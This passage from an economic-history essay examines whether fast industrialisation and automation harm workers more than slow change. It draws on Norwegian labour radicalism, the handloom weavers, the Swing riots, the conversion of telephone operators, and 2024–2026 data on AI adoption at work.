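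Bull had always attributed Norwegian radicalism to more than the speed of industrialisation. Danish and Swedish socialists worked with liberal parties to win democratic reforms, which gave them a reason to be moderate. Norway's liberals had won their constitutional struggle by 1884 and had governed for most of the time since, so Norwegian socialists treated them as opponents. During the war, food ran short in Norway and Sweden while Denmark had plenty. Bull also pointed to Martin Tranmæl, a gifted organiser who led the Norwegian radicals. Christiansen (1995) describes Bull's approach as many-sided, although Bull thought the underlying causes were economic. The less Norway's pace of industrialisation differed from its neighbours', the more of its radicalism these other causes have to explain.

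### Olson on winners and losers

In *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, the economist Mancur Olson (1963) used Galenson's work on Scandinavia as part of a broader argument against the belief that economic growth makes countries politically stable. American officials held that belief strongly at the time and used it to justify foreign aid.

*Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (The American Interest, 2006), an essay about his argument, explains that rapid growth weakens the ties of family, class, caste and guild that attach people to the existing order, both for those who gain and for those who lose. A craftsman whose trade collapses may lose his income, guild and standing, while a merchant who grows rich may find that old families still hold the offices and the prestige. Both have reason to want a different order, and growing cities make it easier for them to organise.

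Olson also thought that rapid growth could make most people poorer for a time. A country that wants to grow quickly has to invest more, which leaves less to consume. Prices often rise faster than wages. The gains may also go to a minority. Suppose five families each earn $100, and growth then leaves three of them with $90 and two with $160. Average income has risen to $118, even though median income has fallen to $90. Countries new to industry rarely have much unemployment relief or other help for people who lose income.

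Olson thought rapid growth could destabilise a society, so he wanted the United States to encourage slow, steady growth. He feared that large amounts of aid to a country just starting to industrialise would make an abrupt change more abrupt. But he thought it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone. He expected his thesis to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least well, because he believed their institutions had developed amid rapid change and adapted to it. On this view, the same speed of change does more harm in a society that is not used to it.

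Individual countries can illustrate opposing theories about fast growth. Olson's examples included Russia before 1917 and Cuba before Fidel Castro's revolution, both of which had been growing fast. But the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, whom Olson cites, drew nearly the opposite lesson from Russia, arguing that industrialisation came too late, after social tensions had had time to build up. The American Interest points out that West Germany and Japan grew very fast after 1945 and became more stable, which it attributes to clear rules imposed by the occupying powers.

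### A test on 589 Norwegian municipalities

Lafferty (1972), in *Industrialization and Labor Radicalism in Norway*, compared fast- and slow-growing districts that shared a government and national parties. He used the 1921 election, in which socialist voters could choose between the radical Labour Party, which won 21.3 percent of the vote, and the moderate Social Democrats, who had broken away from it and won 9.2 percent.

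Lafferty measured industrial activity in work-years, each equal to 300 days of work by one person. The national total rose by about 82 percent between 1905 and 1915, from 110,000 to 201,000. To find where growth had been unusually fast, he calculated for each municipality

$d_i = W_{i,1915} - \left(\hat\alpha + \hat\beta\, W_{i,1905}\right)$

Here $W$ is industrial activity in municipality $i$, and the part in brackets is the level expected in 1915 given its 1905 level and the general trend. A positive $d_i$ means that industry grew more than it typically did in places that started at the same level. A simple difference in percentages would have made highly industrial places look slow, because they had less room to grow.

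He then correlated this figure with each party's share of the vote, and could compare the results with those of an earlier study by the historian Asbjørn Bjørnset. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship between industrial change and the vote, and 0 would mean none.

| Study | Places | Measure of change | Correlation with radical vote | Correlation with moderate vote |
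|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjørnset | 562 rural municipalities | Share of workforce in industry, 1910–20 | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Lafferty | All 589 municipalities | Work-years in industry, 1905–15 | +0.05 | −0.09 |

The relationships run in the direction Bull would have predicted, but industrial change accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in either party's vote. Bjørnset's data also show a slight tendency for radicals to do best where industry had grown or shrunk the most, so decline may have been as unsettling as growth.

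The relationship was much stronger in 73 municipalities where fewer than 200 people lived in built-up areas in 1900 but more than 500 did by 1920. Among them, radicals did better where industry had surged, and moderates did better where it had declined. These municipalities supplied only 15.3 percent of the radical vote. Lafferty thought the most conspicuous of them had probably inspired Bull's theory. He checked five kinds of district for two parties, so one striking result could be a coincidence, but this one appeared where Bull's theory should apply best.

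Other features of a district predicted radical voting more consistently than industrial growth did. In the three least urban kinds of district, radicals did well where many people worked in construction. In towns and newly urbanising places, they did well where many residents had been born in the countryside of another county. Districts with many foreign-born residents leaned towards the moderates, although Lafferty had expected those residents to favour the radicals too.

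He concluded that the intensity of industrialisation mattered less than Bull and Galenson had thought. He still found general support, strong in places, for Bull's wider account, in which uprooted country people and construction crews turned to the radicals while established industrial towns stayed moderate. But he called the evidence far from consistent. Heidar reports that Lafferty's 1974 book on the same subject found no general, clear-cut relationship.

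The finding on construction workers may partly reflect the effect of speed. A company that builds a power station and a factory in three years needs far more labourers at once than one that takes fifteen. If large construction camps made a district radical, faster building could have contributed to that, even though growth in industrial activity was a poor predictor. Lafferty's figures are not enough to settle this, because his measure of construction work dates from 1920, after the surge.

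The election also came six years after the period of growth he measured, and construction workers moved often, so some of the people most affected by a local boom probably voted elsewhere. District averages can't show whether the radicals' votes came from the new workers or their neighbours.

### Rjukan, Odda and the Røros mines

The towns of Rjukan and Odda come closest to Bull's description. In Tinn, the farming municipality around the Rjukan waterfall, the share of people over 15 who worked in industry, crafts or construction rose from 6 percent in 1900 to 39 percent in 1910. Heidar finds that both towns became strongholds of the radical wing and had frequent strikes, and that workers in both introduced the eight-hour day in 1918 without waiting for their employers to agree. Bull, who belonged to the Labour Party, spoke at Rjukan in 1921.

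Companies built Odda in more intense bursts than Rjukan. Odda's main factories and power station went up between 1906 and 1909, while construction around Rjukan lasted from 1904 to 1916. Odda's slump after the First World War was also worse than Rjukan's. By the summer of 1921 all of Odda's main factories stood idle, and about 1,000 men lost their jobs. This fits the idea that faster industrialisation does more harm, but the towns also made different things. Odda depended heavily on the European arms industry, while Rjukan made fertiliser, which people kept buying in peacetime. Heidar thinks the investors in Odda were more eager for a quick profit, which could explain both the hurried building and the risky choice of product.

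The towns' politics also diverged. When the Labour Party split over the Communist International in 1923, Odda's branch joined the new Communist Party and Rjukan's stayed with Labour. Heidar attributes the difference partly to Odda's slump but gives more weight to personal and organisational ties. Odda's activists looked to Bergen for guidance, and the party there sided with the Communists. Rjukan's activists had close contact with Tranmæl and his allies in the capital.

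Radical politics also took hold where no sudden change had occurred. Nilson, in *Landemerker i en partihistorie*, studied the county of Sør-Trøndelag, in the region where Tranmæl built his movement. Its four rural constituencies grew at very different rates:

| Constituency | Population growth, 1900–1920 | Men in industry and mining, 1920 | Labour vote, 1906 | Labour vote, 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
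| Fosen | 5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 21.6% |
| Guldalen | 10% | 11.2% | 32.0% | 44.8% |
| Orkedalen | 17% | 13.5% | 5.8% | 31.5% |
| Strinden | 41% | 15.7% | 22.6% | 41.1% |

Strinden, next to the city of Trondheim, fits Bull's theory, because it urbanised quickly and had a high Labour vote. But Labour was even stronger in Guldalen, where the population grew slowly and industry employed about the same share of men in 1920 as in 1900. Nilson traces Labour's strength there to the copper mines around Røros, which dated from the seventeenth century. The miners had formed unions in the 1880s and fought a long strike in 1900–01. Many of them also farmed, and many farmers had worked in the mines when young, so socialism spread easily down the valley.

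These figures cover the Labour Party before it split, so they measure support for socialism in general. But in 1921, after the split, 91 percent of the county's rural socialists voted for the radicals, compared with 77 percent in Trondheim, which had been industrialising more quickly.

### Huntington's claim and Tilly's reply

The political scientist Samuel Huntington applied a similar argument to the whole world in 1968. He argued that so many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America had suffered coups, riots and civil wars since 1950 because rapid social change had drawn new groups into politics faster than governments could develop parties, legislatures and other institutions to accommodate them. He claimed that the degree of instability depended on the rate of modernisation, and described the historical evidence from the West as overwhelming.

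In *Does Modernization Breed Revolution?* (1973), the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly was not persuaded by Huntington's argument. Most of Huntington's evidence compared different countries over the same few years, and those countries differed in much besides how fast they were changing. Tilly wanted to know what happened within the same country when the rate of change rose or fell.

Tilly and his collaborators assembled records for several European countries and found either no direct relationship between the pace of change and political conflict or a negative one. In France since 1830, periods of rapid urban growth tended to have less collective violence than other periods. Tilly cautioned that this evidence came from only a few countries and that very few people had done such studies.

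He also cited the political scientist Ted Gurr's study of about 1,000 episodes of strife in 114 countries and territories between 1961 and 1965, the most thorough comparison of countries available at the time. Gurr at first found conflict concentrated in countries that were poor but not the poorest, as Huntington's theory would suggest. On closer analysis, the pace of industrialisation and urbanisation explained little. Discrimination, religious divisions, foreign support for rebels and doubts about the government's legitimacy mattered more.

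Tilly also objected that Huntington's argument risked being circular. Huntington judged institutions partly by their ability to absorb new groups, and he tended to recognise weak institutions by the revolutions that followed. Testing the theory would require measuring the strength of institutions before knowing whether a revolution would happen.

Tilly thought that collective violence usually begins when a group makes a claim on the government and the government, or a rival group, resists. His example was Sicily, where Europe's revolutions of 1848 began. Sicily was poor and had little industry, but its middle class resented rule from Naples and its farm workers wanted land back. The two groups combined for a time against a weak monarchy.

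Speed can still matter in this account. Industrial growth creates new groups with new resources, and Tilly accepted that governments may find it harder to control a population whose daily life is changing rapidly. He thought this was one of the most direct ways large economic changes make revolution more likely. But he disagreed with Huntington that faster change reliably produces more conflict, and on that point he had the better evidence.

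### Hardship and violence in France

In 1972 Tilly and the sociologist David Snyder published a statistical study of French collective violence from 1830 to 1960. They counted violent incidents and participants each year and tested whether these numbers followed economic hardship, measured by food prices, the prices of manufactured goods and industrial production. They also tested political explanations, including government repression and the timing of elections. The political measures explained when violence occurred better than the hardship measures, which explained little.

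Among the critics who replied in the same journal, Charles Halaby questioned whether the statistical test had been fair to the hardship explanation. James Davies objected that prices and production do not measure what people expected. He held that people rebel when conditions improve for a time and then worsen sharply while their hopes keep rising. By this theory, a year of average prices could feel intolerable after ten good years. Snyder and Tilly had tried to allow for this by comparing conditions with those of the recent past, but they had no direct record of what people expected.

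The French study tested whether hardship leads to violence, so it too was not a test of whether faster industrialisation does more damage. Its result also weakens any case that Tilly's other evidence could make that rapid change is safe. If people often suffer without rioting, Snyder and Tilly's counts of violence are a poor measure of transition harm, and a peaceful decade of rapid urban growth may still have been a miserable one.

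### What votes and riots leave out

A vote for a radical party is not in itself a harm, and neither is a strike, as the wage disputes that followed Swedish electrification showed. Unskilled workers in Norway's new hydropower districts often moved into better jobs, so some of those who voted for revolution may have been doing well. Olstad (2023), in *The Norwegian Experience*, argues that local union activism helped make large employers willing to compromise, and may have contributed to Norway's stable labour relations from the 1930s. Olson's theory allows for people who gain from a change and are still discontented, but it is a theory of instability, which can occur without much loss.

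Violence is a clearer harm, but how much occurs depends heavily on what the government does. Tilly notes that government forces did most of the killing and injuring in European collective violence, and that many clashes began as peaceful meetings or strikes. Some of the periods with the fewest riots came under dictators such as Franco and Hitler, who crushed any group that might have organised, so a low count of riots does not mean that those years were calm.

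Hardship can also make people less able to protest. Union membership in Tinn fell from 1,507 in 1918 to 544 in 1922 as jobs disappeared. Between 1921 and 1923, 843 people left Rjukan, and the municipality set aside money to help emigrants pay their fares to America. In Odda, a labour newspaper complained in 1923 that unemployment had made young workers apathetic. Heidar thinks the slump helped turn Odda towards the Communists, so election results there reflected some of the distress, most of which would not have shown up in strike or union membership figures.

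Average relationships can also hide rare disasters. The American Interest compares such averages to the safety record of the Comet, the first passenger jet. Comets nearly always landed safely, but a flaw made a few of them break up in the air. Rapid growth might likewise be harmless in most countries and still have contributed to a catastrophe in one or two, such as Germany before 1914. Such cases would barely affect correlations across many countries. But a theory that applies only to a few exceptional cases is very hard to test.

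Later statistical work has reopened the question of how economic change affects unrest, but it has not answered whether the speed of that change matters. Adam Przeworski and his colleagues have long disagreed with Carles Boix and Susan Stokes about whether higher incomes make countries more democratic. Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti found in 2004 that civil conflict in Africa became more likely after economic growth fell, which suggests that slumps are more dangerous than booms.

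In a 2020 paper, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth studied the English farm riots of the early 1830s. They found that parishes where farmers had adopted threshing machines were considerably more likely to have riots, and that the effect was weaker where labourers could find other work nearby. This is good evidence that a labour-saving machine can cause unrest and that alternative jobs reduce it. But like most of the local studies of other technologies, the paper measures the effect of having the machines, not the effect of how fast farmers adopted them.

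## Workers whose trades disappeared quickly or slowly

Measuring harm by votes and riots leaves out people who lose their living without protesting. Wage and census records measure the harm more directly because they can show what members of a trade earned as it shrank and what work they did afterwards. Some trades took half a century to disappear, while others lost all their jobs in a town within minutes.

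### Handloom weavers

From the 1780s, Britain's new spinning mills produced far more cotton yarn than the country's weavers could use. Employers bid up weavers' pay, and many men took up the trade. Allen (2016), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimates that there were close to a quarter of a million weavers at the peak, around 1810–20, and that in the best years they earned two or three times as much as a labourer.

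Most weavers worked at home on yarn that a manufacturer supplied, and the manufacturer paid them by the piece. Allen calculates their weekly income as

$\text{income} = (\text{price of cloth} - \text{cost of yarn} - \text{manufacturer's costs and income}) \times \text{pieces woven}$

Weavers received what was left of the price of cloth after other costs, so a small fall in that price took a large share of their pay. A good weaver made about 2.1 pieces a week, and a piece sold for an average of 279 pence between 1800 and 1814. Allen estimates that it would have sold for 249 pence if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. An 11 percent fall in the price of cloth was therefore enough to eliminate the 63 pence or so a week that they earned above labourers.

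The machine that brought prices down improved slowly. The table gives the average number of times a minute the shuttle crossed the loom during working time, including stoppages.

| Loom | Crossings per minute |
|---|---|
| Good hand weaver | 65 |
| First commercially successful power loom, 1803 | 35 |
| Power loom of 1822 | 76 |
| Power loom of 1836 | 100 |
| Power loom of 1842 | 130 |
| Power loom of 1860 | 200 |

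The early power looms could compete with hand weavers, although they were slower, because factories ran them for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who worked them less than hand weavers earned. Allen argues that the hand weavers' high pay hastened the arrival of the power loom. If they had earned a labourer's wage, a power loom would not have been profitable until it was nearly twice as fast as the 1803 model, a speed inventors did not reach until about 1820.

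Weavers' pay fell much faster than their numbers. Earnings began to fall after 1814 and collapsed in the 1820s, while employment fell later. Weavers and building labourers earned about the same in 1770, but by the middle of the nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much.

The weaving trade was still near its largest when pay began to fall. Some weavers died or left every year, so the trade could stay that large only if newcomers replaced them. Plain weaving was quick to learn, and a weaver's children could start at home. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of English industry, describes the same problem in silk, where established weavers faced competition from people "who picked up the trade hastily".

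Low pay in turn slowed the spread of the machines. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, hand weavers of cheap cloth worked for so little that employers saved almost nothing by replacing them. Allen finds the clearest example in the Irish linen industry. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Ulster's manufacturers still used hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. They switched to power looms in the 1850s, after famine and emigration had made labour scarcer and wages had risen.

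Hand weaving declined slowly partly because weavers kept accepting lower pay, so the long decline gave them little of the breathing space that Polanyi had in mind. A sudden end to the trade in 1815 might have been even worse for existing weavers, since a quarter of a million of them would have needed other work at once, but it would have spared everyone who took up weaving afterwards. The decline also wasn't purely slow, because although machines took decades to replace the weavers, most of the fall in pay came within about fifteen years.

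### Hand spinning and Engels' pause

Hand spinning disappeared sooner after machines arrived. Allen estimates that by 1770 spinning employed most women in Britain, usually in their own cottages. Workable spinning machines came into use in the 1770s, and the price of yarn fell so steeply that women gave up spinning at home. In the 1820s the journalist William Cobbett visited a Gloucestershire village where women had spun wool for the blanket makers of Witney. "This work is all now gone," he wrote. Allen thinks the loss of wives' earnings explains much of the poverty of farm labourers' families, which contemporaries blamed on high birth rates.

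How much each family lost depends on what spinners had earned, and economic historians disagree about that. Allen argues that their wages were high by the eighteenth century, which gave inventors a reason to replace them. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider collected thousands of records of spinners' pay and output, and concluded in 2019 that spinning had been badly paid all along. Allen has defended his view, and the two sides disagree partly about whether the surviving records describe full-time workers. If Humphries and Schneider are right, each spinner lost less money, but poor households may have had little else to fall back on.

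Both trades belong to a longer period that Allen has called Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. In a 2009 paper, Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 percent. Most of the gain went to profits. Wages then caught up in the second half of the nineteenth century.

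Other historians dispute the size and cause of the pause. Gregory Clark uses different price data and finds that wages grew considerably faster. Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf argue that daily wages are a poor guide to yearly income, because historians have misjudged how many days people worked. Britain was also at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and its population roughly doubled during the pause, so war and population growth, as well as machines, could have held wages down.

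If Allen's figures are about right, output per worker grew by only about 0.6 percent a year, yet workers waited two generations for a proper share of the gains from this fairly gradual change. Average real earnings stagnated, but building labourers' earnings rose steadily, farm labourers' hardly changed and hand weavers' collapsed. Allen attributes the period's poverty mainly to the destruction of weaving and other hand trades, which suggests that a person's trade mattered most.

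### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

English farm labourers tried to stop threshing machines by force. Threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested crop, had given them work through the winter, when farms had little other work. The machines took much of it away, and by 1830 labourers in the south and east had also been through several bad years. From August that year they broke machines, burned ricks and sent farmers threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". The authorities executed 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

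Caprettini and Voth, who linked the riots to the machines, used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to find where farmers owned them. To check that the machines caused the riots, they compared parishes with different soils. Where heavy soil suited wheat, farmers bought more machines and there were more riots. The amount of unrest the machines provoked also depended on what else labourers could live on. The effect was weaker where they had other work nearby and stronger where enclosure had already taken away their use of common land.

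The riots are one of the few cases in which workers clearly slowed a machine down. Mokyr (1992), in *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, contrasts them with the handloom weavers' riots of the 1820s, which did not delay the power loom. He expects resistance to work best when the people threatened live close together, have organised before and face a government willing to give way. Britain's government usually sided with the innovators. In 1809, for example, Parliament repealed a 1551 law that banned the gig mill, a machine for finishing woollen cloth.

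Those conditions do not explain the labourers' success very well, since the labourers were scattered and poorly organised and the government punished them severely. The nature of the work probably helped. Farmers had to thresh grain near where it grew, so a farmer who was afraid to use a machine had to hire men with flails, whereas cloth could come from anywhere. Mokyr notes that the woollen industry of the west of England declined in areas where resistance was well organised. The silk weavers of London and the eastern counties opposed power looms so strongly that apparently nobody tried to introduce them there. Manufacturers in Manchester and Macclesfield used the machines and completely undersold the silk weavers, so the local delay did not protect them from competition.

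### Telephone operators

In 1920 about 2 percent of working women in the United States were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, began replacing them in 1919 with mechanical switches that callers controlled with a dial. The conversion took almost sixty years nationally but was abrupt in each place. After two or three years of preparation, engineers cut the switchboard's wires and connected the mechanical switch within minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924. Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not convert until March 1939.

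Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure what happened to the operators. They found conversion dates in company archives and some 26,000 newspaper pages, and concentrated on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had converted by 1940. Women are hard to trace between censuses because most changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that genealogists had put online, which let them follow about 27,000 operators for ten years. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood:

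$Y_i = \beta_1\, O_i C_i + \beta_2\, O_i + \delta_c + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i$

Here $Y_i$ is woman $i$'s situation ten years later. $O_i$ is 1 if she was an operator at the start, and $C_i$ is 1 if her city converted in the meantime. $\delta_c$ covers anything that affected all working women in her city during the decade, and $X_i$ is her own characteristics. $\beta_2$ is the usual difference between operators and their neighbours, and $\beta_1$ is then the effect of conversion on operators.

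| Effect of conversion, ten years later | Aged 16–20 at the start | Aged 21–25 | Aged 26 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5 points | −8 points | −13 points |
| In work | −3 to −4 points, uncertain | no clear change | −7 points |
| Typical pay in her occupation, if working | −6% | −6% | −3 to −4%, uncertain |

Among the older women, many of whom had made a career of the job, employment fell about half as much as the number still working as operators. The average losses look modest partly because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, so the women who wanted to stay must have lost more than the averages in the table. The pay figures also miss anyone who found work in a well-paid occupation but earned less than was usual for it.

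The next generation did much better. Conversion immediately cut the number of young women working as operators by 50 to 80 percent, but had no detectable effect on the share of young women in work. The share of young women's jobs that were operator jobs fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and in secretarial work by 0.5. Much of the new secretarial work was in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Some of the new jobs were worse, especially for women under 21, whose occupations paid about 2 percent less on average. The employment estimate is also so imprecise that Feigenbaum and Gross could only just rule out a loss as large as the number of operator jobs lost.

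The recovery depended on other employers hiring. Young women's employment did fall after conversion in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe, and new work appeared more slowly in manufacturing cities, whose factories mostly hired men.

### Why AT&T took sixty years

AT&T was slow to replace its operators because their work was tied to the rest of its system, not because it wanted to protect them. Almon Strowger had invented mechanical switching in 1889, and Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* why the company took so long to use it. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them for billing, helped confused callers and reported faults. Before AT&T could replace them, it had to redesign its telephones, directories, billing and buildings. It also had to print letters on the dial so that callers could dial exchanges that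 had names instead of numbers.

At the time, the machines paid for themselves only in large cities. A network of $n$ subscribers has $n(n-1)/2$ possible connections, or over a billion for 45,000 subscribers, so manual switching became slow and expensive as cities grew. A small town could manage with a few operators. AT&T therefore converted most big cities first and reached smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew. The Depression and a wartime shortage of copper caused further delays. AT&T's own choices also affected the timing, since independent companies had been installing automatic switches in small towns well before AT&T did, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank.

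The slow pace still helped many operators. They kept their jobs for decades after the technology arrived, as Price (2019) notes in *Goodbye, Operator*. Telephone use grew so quickly that the number of operators kept rising for much of that time. Censuses counted about 135,000 in the telephone industry in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. Conversable Economist's *Telephone switchboard operators rise and fall* (2020) gives 342,000 at telephone companies in 1950, 40,000 in 1984 and fewer than 2,000 by 2020, though these figures may not be strictly comparable with the census counts. Operators whose exchange closed could sometimes transfer to one that had not converted. Feigenbaum and Gross find that displaced operators, especially those over 20, were more likely to move away.

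However, a woman in Lowell was protected because her city converted fourteen years later than Lawrence, and the change was just as sudden when it came. The two or three years of preparation could have helped more. As many as 40 percent of operators left each year. At that rate, a company that stopped permanent hiring three years before conversion would have had about 22 percent of its original staff left ($0.6^3$). AT&T expected the machines to eliminate up to 80 percent of operators' jobs in large cities, so in principle it could have filled the vacancies with temporary workers and dismissed almost no permanent staff. This calculation assumes that everyone was equally likely to leave, but the older women, who lost most, tended to stay.

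AT&T converted large cities one exchange at a time and smaller cities usually all at once, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether pace matters. Feigenbaum and Gross found similar results in both for young women starting work, who adjusted well either way, so gradual conversion apparently made little difference to them. Their study of existing operators covers only the smaller cities, so it cannot show whether gradual conversion was less harmful to women who already had the job.

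### Routine jobs and Chinese imports

The economist Guido Matias Cortes measured a 16 percent wage gap between American routine workers and similar workers, which Lehr and Restrepo used in their model. The gap opened between 1985 and 2007, widening by less than 1 percentage point a year on average. At that pace, few of the workers would have noticed a sudden change.

David Autor and colleagues measured a faster change, caused by trade rather than a new machine. US imports from China tripled within a few years. According to Lehr and Restrepo's summary, the average worker in an exposed industry lost a total of about half a year's earnings between 1992 and 2007, compared with workers in other industries. Workers whose pay was already low lost the most. They often moved to another factory job that imports then threatened too, while better-paid workers tended to leave manufacturing without losing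 much.

On these figures, the slow change did more damage, but the figures measure different things. If the wage gap for routine workers grew evenly from 1985, they would have lost about 0.9 of a year's pay over the first sixteen years, nearly twice the loss from Chinese imports over the same length of time. Cortes measures a gap in wages, while Autor measures total earnings, which also fall when people are out of work. Autor's figure is also an average across whole industries, in which many people made goods that China did not export. Lehr and Restrepo's model concentrates the losses on the 1.6 percent of American workers whose jobs the imports disrupted, and estimates their lifetime loss at 9.5 to 12 percent, compared with 1 to 3 percent for routine workers. By that measure, the fast shock looks much worse for each person it hit, although it hit far fewer people.

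### Pace, other jobs, age and help

The evidence is strongest that the availability of other jobs matters, because two of these studies compare places that got the same machine but differed in what other work they offered. Threshing machines caused less unrest where labourers could find other work, and dial telephones reduced young women's employment only where the Depression was worst. Spinners and weavers fit the same pattern. Weaving boomed as spinning collapsed, but it mainly drew in men, so it did less for the women who had lost spinning work.

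Age also mattered, separately from the pace of the change, since operators of every age in a town faced the same conversion on the same day. Women over 25 were the most likely to end up without work. Age partly reflects how much of a career someone had built, because the younger women had less to lose and more of them were about to leave the job.

Few of these workers got enough help to show whether such help works. In the early 1930s the Women's Bureau, a federal agency, surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities where the telephone companies had asked local businesses to find them jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, 33 had jobs elsewhere, and the other 27 had neither. Many of the women had been unemployed for a time and then earned less. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the companies' efforts helped.

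Pace is the hardest to judge because its effect depends on how quickly workers leave each trade. A trade can shrink without layoffs as long as it shrinks no faster than people leave. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, retirement removes a fortieth of the original workforce each year, so a trade that stops recruiting halves in twenty years. At the operators' turnover of 40 percent a year, it would halve in about sixteen months. A five-year transition could therefore do little harm to most operators but ruin weavers.

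That calculation depends on newcomers staying out of the trade. Converted telephone exchanges hired few young women, and the next generation went into offices and restaurants. People kept entering hand weaving while its pay fell, so the extra years brought more workers into a dying trade. More time would have helped the weavers more if something had kept newcomers out before earnings fell close to subsistence.

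## How fast AI is spreading and what harm has been measured

Whether AI threatens workers as badly as the power loom did depends partly on how fast it is taking over their work, and that speed is hard to determine. AI systems have become much more capable since 2025. The number of people who use them at work has grown more slowly, and AI still affects only a small share of working time.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
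|---|---|---|
| Freelance projects AI does at least as well as a professional | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
| Employed Americans who use generative AI for work | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| American firms that use AI in any part of the business | 17% (late 2025) | 24% (October 2026) |
| Work hours in which Americans use generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
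| Work hours they think it saves | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |

### Capability, use and depth of use

The freelance figures come from a test that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic published the latest score, for its model Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. But the index measures what clients could get from AI, not how many of them have stopped hiring freelancers.

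The best source on AI use at work is a quarterly survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. It covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. If all workers eventually use it, the logistic formula and the past year's growth imply that use will take about 10 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual level. Growth since the third quarter of 2024 implies about 15 years. If use levels off at 60 percent of workers, the past year's growth implies about 6 years. These estimates fall between the fast and slow paths in Levy Yeyati's simulations, or just outside the slow one, but those paths describe how fast a technology displaces people, and many workers use AI without displacing anyone.

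Counts of firms are less consistent. The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks, and until late 2025 it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that the share rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The bureau then began asking about AI in any business function, which immediately raised the figure. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that by October 2026 about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 to 23 percent of firms with fewer than 20.

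The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of businesses were then unsure whether they used it. That share had risen, but nobody has established that the new wording caused the increase. Comparisons between answers given before and after either change are unreliable.

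Surveys also disagree because they count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared surveys and found that about 18 percent of firms and 41 percent of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. A third survey, of business executives, gave 78 percent. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Census figure for firms counts a ten-person landscaping company the same as a bank with 40,000 staff, while the executives' survey gives large firms more weight. If an executive says that a large company uses AI somewhere, all its employees count toward the survey's figure.

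These figures don't show how much of the work has changed. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they performed, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI, but no task had an adoption rate above 70 percent among the workers who performed it.

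The time savings in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* are small too. By people's own estimates, they average 2.2 percent of a 40-hour week across all workers, or about 53 minutes. Firms also tend to use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, finds that 57 percent of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

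Depth of use will probably increase. Bick and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and that people whose jobs included tasks well suited to AI were more likely to use it for their other tasks. Learning to use AI seems to take some initial effort and to make each further use easier.

### AI, computers and electricity on one clock

Comparisons of AI with earlier technologies depend heavily on which starting date is used, as comparisons of electricity with computers did. Esposito and Zhang try to solve this by identifying the same three stages in each technology's history: a scientific or engineering breakthrough, a first usable product, and a product that became the mass standard. They count years from the first usable product.

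| Technology | First usable product | Use at work about six to eight years later |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power line from Niagara Falls, 1896 | 10% of factory power (year 8) |
| Personal computer | Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 25% of workers (year 7) |
| Internet | Commercial internet, 1995 | 42% of workers (year 6) |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, February 2019 | 45% of workers (year 7) |

By this method, AI has spread at work about as fast as the internet did and much faster than the computer, which took sixteen years to reach 46 percent of workers. Esposito and Zhang conclude that AI's spread has been fast but not unprecedented. Electricity's place in the ranking is less meaningful because its figure measures power, while the others measure people.

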